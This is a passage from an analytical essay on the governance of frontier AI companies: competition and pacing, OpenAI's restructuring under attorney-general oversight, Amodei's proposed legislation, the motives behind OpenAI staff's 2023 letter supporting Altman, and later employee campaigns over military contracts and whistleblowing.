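However, the rival's pace might change. It could speed up, because new customers would bring it money for computing power, or slow down if it had relied on copying the leader's methods. Amodei accepts that a company in front "accelerates the field", so a more cautious leader might slow its followers somewhat.

Competition also makes managers less willing to give way. Suppose two developers would each lose $5 billion if both waited two months, but either would lose $20 billion by waiting alone. A company willing to give up as much as $10 billion to stop its staff from walking out would accept the joint delay but refuse to delay alone. The same staff pressure therefore works only if the rival has to wait too. The staff letter of July 2026 fits this reasoning, because it asked the US government to help pace the whole industry.

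In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a version of this argument from inside the industry, warning that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did, but thought that limiting the rate of progress would require companies to coordinate. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

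Companies can also copy one another's caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled that when recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he wrote, those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, leverage over one developer can improve several. But this is the recollection of a chief executive with a company to promote. Rivals will also copy a published safety test much more readily than a delay that loses them customers, and Amodei himself wants legislation as well.

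### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

The restructuring of OpenAI tested whether public officials could protect its mission better than OpenAI's board had. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's firing and return set the restructuring in motion. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" its business. The nonprofit, which had controlled everything since 2019, would have hired its own staff and done charitable work in areas such as health care and education, with no more say over AI than any other minority shareholder.

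Investors soon gave OpenAI a financial reason to restructure quickly. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, on terms that could cut the total to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year.

Opponents were already organising. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, wanted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to work out what the for-profit company would owe the nonprofit for giving up control. Weissman's estimate was at least $30 billion (The Markup, 2025). On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Former employees also appealed to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, in the *Not for Private Gain* letter. OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, that the April petition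 contained "serious misconceptions".

OpenAI had conceded the main point ten days earlier, when it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had begun a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Unlike civic groups and former staff, who could only ask, Jennings and Bonta could go to court.

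SoftBank's deadline probably helped the two officials. Each month they withheld approval brought OpenAI closer to losing up to $20 billion, which gave the company a strong reason to accept their conditions. SoftBank meant the deadline to weaken the nonprofit's control, but it may have made OpenAI more willing to preserve some of that control.

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object either. OpenAI completed the restructuring the same day, about two months before SoftBank's deadline.

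### What investors won and what they did not

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

Investors' biggest gain was the end of the profit caps. The foundation gave up its right to all profits above the caps and now receives its portion as a shareholder, along with a warrant for more shares if certain conditions are met. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or what the old caps were worth, so outsiders can't calculate how much the public gave up.

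Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier and its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April letter, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit had lost both its reserved right to govern AGI and the exclusion of AGI technology from Microsoft's licence.

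Only the foundation, not investors, can appoint the company's directors. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the foundation picks the replacements. If each share carried one vote, shareholders other than the foundation would originally have held 74 percent of the votes. Removing a director over the foundation's opposition would have required about nine-tenths of those votes, including Microsoft's. The shares OpenAI sold in 2026 will have changed these figures.

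OpenAI's directors also cannot consider investors' returns when they decide about safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's charter to state that, on safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any ...". This is much stricter than the usual balancing duty at a public benefit corporation. The directors may still weigh profit on other subjects. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying, which could affect safety just as much.

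The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot sit on the board.

Critics doubted that the foundation would use its powers. At the time of the deal, everyone on its board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would in effect supervise themselves, although they must take annual training on their separate duties. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports similar objections from other experts and advocates.

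The warrant may also make the foundation less cautious. It pays out if OpenAI's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years, or nearly 17 percent a year on average. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee toward releasing models sooner. The extra money would go to charity, not to the directors, so the temptation should be weaker than for an employee with shares. But directors who believe in their charity's work may still want more money for it.

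Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has since used its power to halt a release. California's agreement requires OpenAI to report publicly each year on its mission, but doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions. If the committee has never formally stopped a release, it might have approved whatever the company wanted, or it might have had the faults fixed before a vote.

The committee's clearest power also applies to releases, but a developer can use a powerful model internally to build the next one without releasing either. The committee reviews safety during development and has the right to approve safety-related actions, so it may be able to intervene earlier. However, the agreement leaves the exact scope to other documents, at least one of which is not public.

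The attorneys general defended the nonprofit's control more successfully than the 2023 board had, even though investors could withhold $20 billion. But they did not set OpenAI's pace. Their conditions include no minimum testing period and no limit on how quickly one model may follow another. Their authority also came from OpenAI's origins as a charity, so they could not have imposed the same terms on Google or Anthropic.

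### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would cover every developer whose models are among the most capable. It would require them to assess the risks whenever they began training such a model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers could block releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do at some banks.

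Amodei also wants the law to limit how fast AI can improve itself. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. It could not train or deploy a model above certain capability levels unless safety and security had kept up. He opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

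Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends a wait of up to 90 days for everyone, but Anthropic, acting alone, has started with only 14. This gap fits the competition argument well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connected the shorter wait with pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen.

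The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer almost speechlessly inadequate. He supposed that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Over six generations, Anthropic's own wait of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Only the legal wait could provide roughly the "even an extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September to gain for safety research. These totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep improving AI with older models during each wait.

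Anthropic has accepted some larger delays without a law requiring them. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Evidently a company could be cautious despite competition, at least if it was in a strong position.

Other companies' leaders have asked for government action too. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each developer proving its safeguards before going further. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, saw "no path forward without regulation". The leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Amodei argues that only a law can ensure everyone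 complies.

### Who would write the rules

Regulators may end up serving the companies they regulate, a failure known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Sacks argued that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell only one family of models. The many small firms that make custom models for businesses would find those costs much harder to bear.

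A $20 million audit, for example, would hardly matter to a company that had just raised $122 billion, but it would take two-fifths of a start-up's $50 million. To avoid this, Amodei proposes exempting companies that are not near the frontier. That would protect most start-ups, though VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

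Some who favor regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, a column in the left-leaning New Republic, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. From the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objected that the companies had no need to capture rules they had created themselves. If every developer slows equally, the leader stays ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was proposing to slow a race his company was winning.

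Amodei's proposals differ in how much they would favour large companies. Compulsory audits burden smaller developers most, as Sacks says. The waiting period would mainly affect whoever had just trained the strongest model, and could give competitors time to catch up. Legislators could keep the waiting period and find a cheaper form of audit, so Amodei's stake in the outcome is a reason to examine each rule separately.

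*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers to discipline AI through product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause. Europe's strict liability rules are due to take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability does not require a regulator to approve each model, and a small firm with a harmless product would pay little. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters, since even Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover less than 1 percent of the $20 trillion loss in the earlier example.

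Regulators may also lack the knowledge to do the job. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which included a stronger government centre for testing frontier models. It found that the most important requirements, such as evaluations of severe risks and comparable safety reports, depended on prerequisites the framework did not state. For instance, an agency can't compare two companies' results until somebody has settled what to measure. California's agreement with OpenAI does little to supply this knowledge. It lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review a change of control or similar transactions, but not to judge whether a model is dangerous.

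A law could instead make companies use their own experts more carefully. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. OpenAI's competitors would then share part of its arrangement, so a company with a cautious committee would be at less of a disadvantage. But they would also share the arrangement's weaknesses, including committee members who share the company's outlook and depend on its managers for information.

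Legislation may arrive too late. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared politics to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Eleven weeks after his September essay, Congress had passed no new law in response, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a cold reception outside Anthropic for his latest proposals. However, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan had updated her FRONTIER Act to cover catastrophic risks from AI that improves itself.

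California's position also shows how governments can come to depend on developers. Its agreement with OpenAI emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue the company brings, and commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state. But the nonprofit's directors can consent to a move if they decide that the mission or their legal duties require it, and they need to give the attorney general only 21 days' notice before doing so. A state that wants to slow the company down therefore has to consider what it would lose if the company left.

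## Why OpenAI's staff sided with Altman

People who hold the four views read the staff letter of November 2023 differently, partly because they disagree about why the directors fired Altman. If the directors wanted to slow down a dangerous project, then 747 employees threatened to leave over a safety decision, and the letter is strong evidence that staff leverage pushes toward speed. The letter is much weaker evidence if the directors had another reason.

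### Whether the firing was about safety

In their public statement, the directors accused Altman of not being candid with them but named no particular danger. They described the company as "deliberately structured to advance our mission" and said it needed new leadership, according to the full text copied into the forum post *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. An unnamed source soon told Bloomberg that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialisation, safety and the speed of development, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*.

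Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, contradicted at least part of this. In a post on X at 1 a.m. on the Monday, Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the directors' reasoning before taking the job. He said they "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

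The directors' choice of Shear suggests that they had safety in mind. A person familiar with their discussions told the South China Morning Post that Shear won them over because he had recognised the threats AI presents. His use of the word "specific" is weaker evidence. Some readers thought he would hardly have needed the word if safety had played no part, but that is a lot to infer from one word in a late-night post.

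WilmerHale, a law firm that a committee of OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023, conducted the most thorough inquiry. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not removed him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

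OpenAI did not publish the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check the summary against it. WilmerHale was also working for a committee of the board that took office under the deal for Altman's return. Still, the summary doesn't simply favour Altman, because WilmerHale found that the old directors had accurately described their reasons in the public statement in which they accused him of a lack of candour.

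More detail came out in spring 2026, when a federal court in Oakland, California, heard *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, had sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission and enriched themselves. Toner testified on video that Sutskever had started the process by confiding his concerns to her. She attributed the board's decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026).

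Sutskever had written a report at the other directors' request. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) quotes two of its allegations, that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". The jury also heard recorded testimony from Murati, who said that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, spoke of misunderstandings and "a big difference of opinion".

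Sutskever's second charge and WilmerHale's finding could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a board can worry about safety in two ways. It can disagree with the chief executive about a particular risk, for example over whether a model needs another month of testing, or it can doubt that the chief executive would tell it about the risk.

Most of the evidence suggests that the board was worried about oversight. Toner complained in 2024 that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, Fortune (2024) reported. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had released it without telling them. Neither was arguing that ChatGPT itself was dangerous. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", just as the stakes for safety were about to get much higher,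 according to Piedmont Exedra.

Musk's lawyers gave a similar example, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert, said that if this were true, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. If directors don't hear about skipped reviews, they can't stop a dangerous release.

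On the weekend of the firing, Silicon UK cited the technology news site The Information as reporting that Sutskever told staff Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development. This was before any lawsuit gave people a reason to slant their accounts. The report fits Shear's remark, WilmerHale's finding and the later testimony, but it fits less well with the account of Bloomberg's source, who described a disagreement about speed.

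If the dispute was about oversight, OpenAI's employees were not being asked to choose between a safer plan and a faster one. Anyone who read Shear's post before signing knew that the firing was not about a specific safety disagreement and that the board still wanted to sell products. Some may have expected Shear to slow the company down anyway, given his views. The signatories also asked for new independent directors, so they were not demanding a company without a board.

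The employees who signed the letter may still have weakened oversight. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The letter demanded both Altman's return and the board's resignation, so an employee who wanted only one had to ask for both or refuse to sign.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without establishing why the directors fired Altman or why the staff wanted him back. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors did not reach Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the mission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Even that claim concerned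 whether the defendants broke a charitable trust, which the jurors could have decided without determining the directors' or the staff's motives.

The testimony is more useful here than the verdict, because the witnesses gave it under oath and faced questions from both sides. But most of them had something to protect. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision, Altman was defending his job, and Sutskever and Murati had each founded a company that competes with OpenAI.

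### Shares and the fear of collapse

If employees signed the letter to protect their equity, they would probably have wanted Altman back at OpenAI rather than to follow him to Microsoft. Moving would have ended the share sale and might have made their OpenAI equity worthless. Those with the most unsold shares would also probably have signed soonest.

Employees' comments about Microsoft fit this explanation. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays Business Insider's interviews with current and former employees soon after the crisis. Staff thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and many were relieved not to have to go there. One said Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity" were at stake. A former employee still in touch with colleagues called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff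 that ultimately worked".

The sums were large even for ordinary staff. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, which drew on the same interviews, put typical base salaries at $300,000 and up, with an equity package of $2 million over four years, or $500,000 a year. Microsoft had promised to match employees' pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that the company would make up for the equity staff would leave behind.

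These interviews are suggestive, but a handful of anonymous people can't represent 747 employees. The interviewees also disagree about how serious the threat was. Some insiders said that employees really were ready to quit, but for other AI start-ups, which would mean they were bluffing only about where they would go.

Microsoft doesn't seem to have wanted the move much either. DailyAI reports that people inside the company saw the mass hiring as a last resort. According to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Nadella testified that he had asked OpenAI's board for clarity while making contingency plans to hire Altman and others, and denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

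Witnesses at the trial disclosed some individual stakes at 2026 values. Sutskever estimated his at about $7 billion. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, confirmed that his was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar, or more than $50 million, according to KTVU. OpenAI's valuation had risen about tenfold since the 2023 share sale, from $86 billion to $852 billion. A tenth of Sutskever's figure is roughly $700 million, but that is only a crude guess at his 2023 stake, because OpenAI had since issued new shares and changed its structure, and his holding may have changed too.

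Achiam's case also shows that someone with a large equity stake may have cared about caution long before getting that stake. At a staff meeting in February 2018, when OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit with no equity to give, he told Musk that racing to build AGI was unsafe and reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. His testimony can't show whether the equity later changed what he was willing to say.

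If employees mainly feared that the company would collapse, we would expect even those who thought badly of Altman to sign the letter. The two best-documented signatories thought badly of him and signed anyway. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

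Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before he voted to remove Altman. He signed the letter three days after the vote. He testified that he didn't want OpenAI to be destroyed, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

Equity alone can't explain both decisions, because Sutskever presumably held much the same stake on the Friday as on the Monday. But the company was in more danger by Monday. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the firing to destabilise OpenAI, so on Friday he may have seen no threat to either the mission or his shares. By Monday he had reason to fear for both. He once turned down a salary of $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, which is slight evidence that he acted for the mission.

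The same difficulty applies to the rest of the staff. A collapse would have both ended their research and made their shares worthless, so people with very different motives had reason to sign. Even an employee who cared only about safety might have signed. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, an online discussion among outsiders, one contributor speculated that safety researchers might expect to do more good at Microsoft, if it became the leading developer, than in the "empty shell" of OpenAI.

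Fear of collapse also explains late signatures better than early ones. OpenAI was in some danger before the letter, because Brockman had resigned and Nadella had offered jobs to his and Altman's colleagues. But most of the danger came from the threat of a mass departure, which employees didn't make until they began signing. The first few hundred signatories probably had another reason as well.

### Loyalty, anger and pressure

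Loyalty to Altman doesn't seem to fully explain the revolt. If it did, the people closest to him should have been his strongest supporters. Brockman resigned within hours, but Murati and Sutskever don't fit that pattern. Loyal staff should also have been content to follow Altman anywhere, yet some employees were relieved to avoid Microsoft. Sohail also reports that the staff had no "cult-like relationship" with Altman.

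Loyalty may have been stronger among people who saw less of Altman. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he still approved every hire, so everyone who joined under him had his approval. He and Brockman may also have encouraged this loyalty. McCauley testified that the directors heard the two were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is second-hand, but if the calls took place, many employees heard Altman's side while the directors told them almost nothing.

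The board's silence about its reasons also angered people. If anger at the board was the main motive, a clear explanation would have kept many employees from signing the letter, and those with no shares would have been as angry as those whose shares were worth millions. The signatories wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", as quoted by Tech Monitor. Shear heard similar complaints from employees on his first day and wrote that the handling of the removal had "seriously damaged our trust". WilmerHale later found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Even Murati, who had her own complaints about Altman, pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

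A public letter is weak evidence of its signatories' motives, though, because people usually put their most respectable reasons in it. Employees who wanted to sell their shares would be unlikely to say so to a nonprofit's board. Employees also kept signing after Shear promised an independent investigation early that Monday. But he offered a report within 30 days, and they had to decide that day.

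The directors' silence probably strengthened the other motives as well. An employee who had seen Sutskever's report might have had to weigh a serious charge against a large sum of money. Because the directors gave employees no evidence, even a modest fear for the company or for their own shares could have been enough to make them side with Altman.

If colleagues pressured each other to sign, some people would have signed despite private doubts. A secret ballot would then have shown less than 97 percent support, and the doubters should have been among the last to sign. Sohail reports that some employees felt pressured to sign. One contributor to the online discussion compared the result to elections in communist countries. If Altman came back, the missing names would effectively be a public list of people who disliked the boss. Another contributor pointed out that the people with the most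 stock tend to be managers, whose requests are hard to refuse.

The pace of signing is consistent with this. When an early count showed 505 signatures, about 265 of the 770 employees had not signed. By the end of the day, 242 of them (roughly nine in ten) had. Each new signature made it easier to identify those who still hadn't signed. But the count would have risen in much the same way if nearly everyone agreed with the letter and some people saw it later, after a weekend with little sleep.

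### What the timing of signatures could show

No published source shows whether staff with little equity signed the letter less often than staff with a lot, which would be the most useful evidence for testing the argument about superstakeholders. OpenAI could probably find out by comparing staff hired just under a year before the firing with staff hired just over a year before, since the two groups would have been alike in most respects other than equity. Under the one-year vesting wait that then applied, someone hired 11 months before the firing would normally have had nothing to sell in the coming tender offer, while someone hired 13 months before would have owned a quarter of their grant.

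The final list of names would not help much with this comparison, because only 23 people did not sign. Suppose 200 of the 770 employees owned no shares yet and were twice as likely as the others to refuse. Nine or ten of the 23 would then come from that group, compared with an expected six if equity made no difference. A gap of three or four people could easily be chance.

The time of each signature would help explain why employees signed. If employees who were about to sell shares signed hours before similar colleagues who had none, the share sale probably influenced them. If signatures clustered just after a team's manager had signed, employees probably felt pressure to follow. A burst of signatures after Nadella offered jobs, or after a rumour that the sale was dead, would suggest that employees were reacting to that news. Employees' private messages from that weekend might show whether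 they signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, which the timing could not.

If the directors had waited until the share sale had closed and employees had been paid, a revolt on the same scale would have been much harder to attribute to the sale, though employees would still have had other shares to protect. When a contributor to the online discussion asked why the board didn't wait, another replied that Altman would have found out and might have forced Toner off the board first. The directors who wanted Altman out needed Sutskever's vote for their majority of four out of six. Without Toner, they would have had three votes out of five and a vacancy to fill.

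## What staff have used their leverage for

OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023, and people still disagree about why they wanted him back. In other campaigns, AI workers have stated their aims more clearly, and some have asked for more caution.

The sacrifices staff make in these campaigns are evidence of how much they care. A reader of one resignation essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), recommended noticing when people signal their principles at "zero cost". The staff's leverage depends on how much the employer would lose by ignoring them. The 747 people who threatened to leave OpenAI risked fairly little, because Microsoft had promised them all jobs, but OpenAI stood to lose almost its whole workforce. A researcher who resigns alone may damage their career and leave the company with only one vacancy to fill.

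### Project Maven

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). It also promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The staff had changed company policy on military work, but not on the pace of AI.

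According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the work continued after the data-analysis company Palantir took over the contract, and the Pentagon later used Anthropic's models through Maven. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

Google also made another revolt harder to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Lovely writes that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

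### A departure that created a competitor

In 2021 a group of researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, hoping to develop AI more safely. They included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, whose research at OpenAI had described how models improve as they grow. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, credit Anthropic with some of the strongest evidence that developers can build safety into a system from the start. But they argue that its success with Claude sped up the product race its founders had partly hoped to moderate, and that Kaplan's findings guided the scaling of models at both companies.

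Fletcher and Khan don't estimate how fast OpenAI would have moved without competition from Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT months before Anthropic released Claude, so Anthropic can hardly have started the race, but it may well have sped it up.

Founding a company gave these researchers powers they had lacked as employees. Anthropic could refuse a Pentagon contract, and in June 2026 it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It could make that call with some authority because it had one of the best models, but it has to build the next one quickly to stay in that position.

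### How equity keeps people quiet

Google showed in 2017 that higher pay can keep discontented staff from leaving. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Lovely cites a New York Times report that Google responded by raising the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, who stayed.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. Leike said publicly that safety had not kept pace with the company's products, and then joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved their team. The same month, it also set up a Safety and Security Committee, an early version of the one that can now halt a release, so the resignations may have helped to strengthen oversight.

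Most people who left OpenAI said much less than Leike, and Vox reported a likely reason that month. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose even their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that The New York Times put at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

After the Vox report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company released former staff from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

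A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a departing employee has $1.5 million in vested shares and sees a 10 percent chance of losing them by speaking out. Speaking out then has an expected cost of $150,000. Even without such a contract, anyone waiting for a tender offer has reason to avoid criticizing the company.

The argument about superstakeholders is that equity makes people want growth. Equity can also keep people who still want caution from saying so. When that happens, outsiders who judge a workforce by its public objections will underestimate how many people object.

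Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. The Hill reported that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. The signatories asked AI companies to drop any agreement that bars criticism over risks, and called themselves "among the few people who can hold them accountable". OpenAI had already given up its threat to equity by then, so the letter did not cause that change.

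It may have had more influence on lawmakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited it in a discussion of how to protect whistleblowers, and that September California enacted SB 53, which gives AI developers' staff some protections.

Whistleblowers often face serious consequences. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) looked at 30 people from various fields and found that speaking out harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent of them. Four received death threats. Only 13 percent had reported anonymously, compared with nearly half of those who signed *A Right to Warn*. The 30 came from lists of notable cases, so lesser-known whistleblowers may fare better or worse.

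Contracts still keep some AI staff quiet. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that in principle she is barred for life from criticising Google (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). In November, *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* (Rochefort, 2026) described DeepMind staff who wanted to free themselves from contract terms that stop them from revealing what they know about AI's effects.

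### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products within six months.

On 26 February, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses. They wrote that the government was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and they hoped to defeat this tactic by letting each workforce know where the other stood. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* counted nearly a thousand signatures across the two companies.

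The companies gave in anyway. Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, Axios reported on 27 February in *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But OpenAI made its own deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, according to Fortune (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy.

Altman later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT by then, so his response can't be credited to staff pressure alone. A lawyer who examined the public parts of OpenAI's and Google's contracts told Nolan that OpenAI's seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance, while Google's did not.

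Google's staff tried again in April, when news of the company's own classified contract leaked. Nearly 600 signed a new protest letter, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google signed the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract says that nobody should use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits.

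Google's managers had less to fear from their staff in April 2026 than in 2018, because layoffs had made employees easier to replace and less willing to take risks. They had more to fear from the government, which had punished Anthropic for refusing. Giving way to staff in 2018 had lost Google one contract. Several competitors had also accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was doing nothing unusual.

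In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, describes trying to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, to threaten to resign. Turner thought this might succeed even if a petition with a thousand signatures would not. More than 250 DeepMind staff signed a petition asking Dean to fight the deal, according to a Substack version of Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but because the contract contained no binding limits, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign.

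Turner left in June without another job. Dean left in August, and according to a later note to the same essay, no public information connects his departure with the contract. If Dean never made leaving conditional on anything, the episode can't show how much leverage he had.

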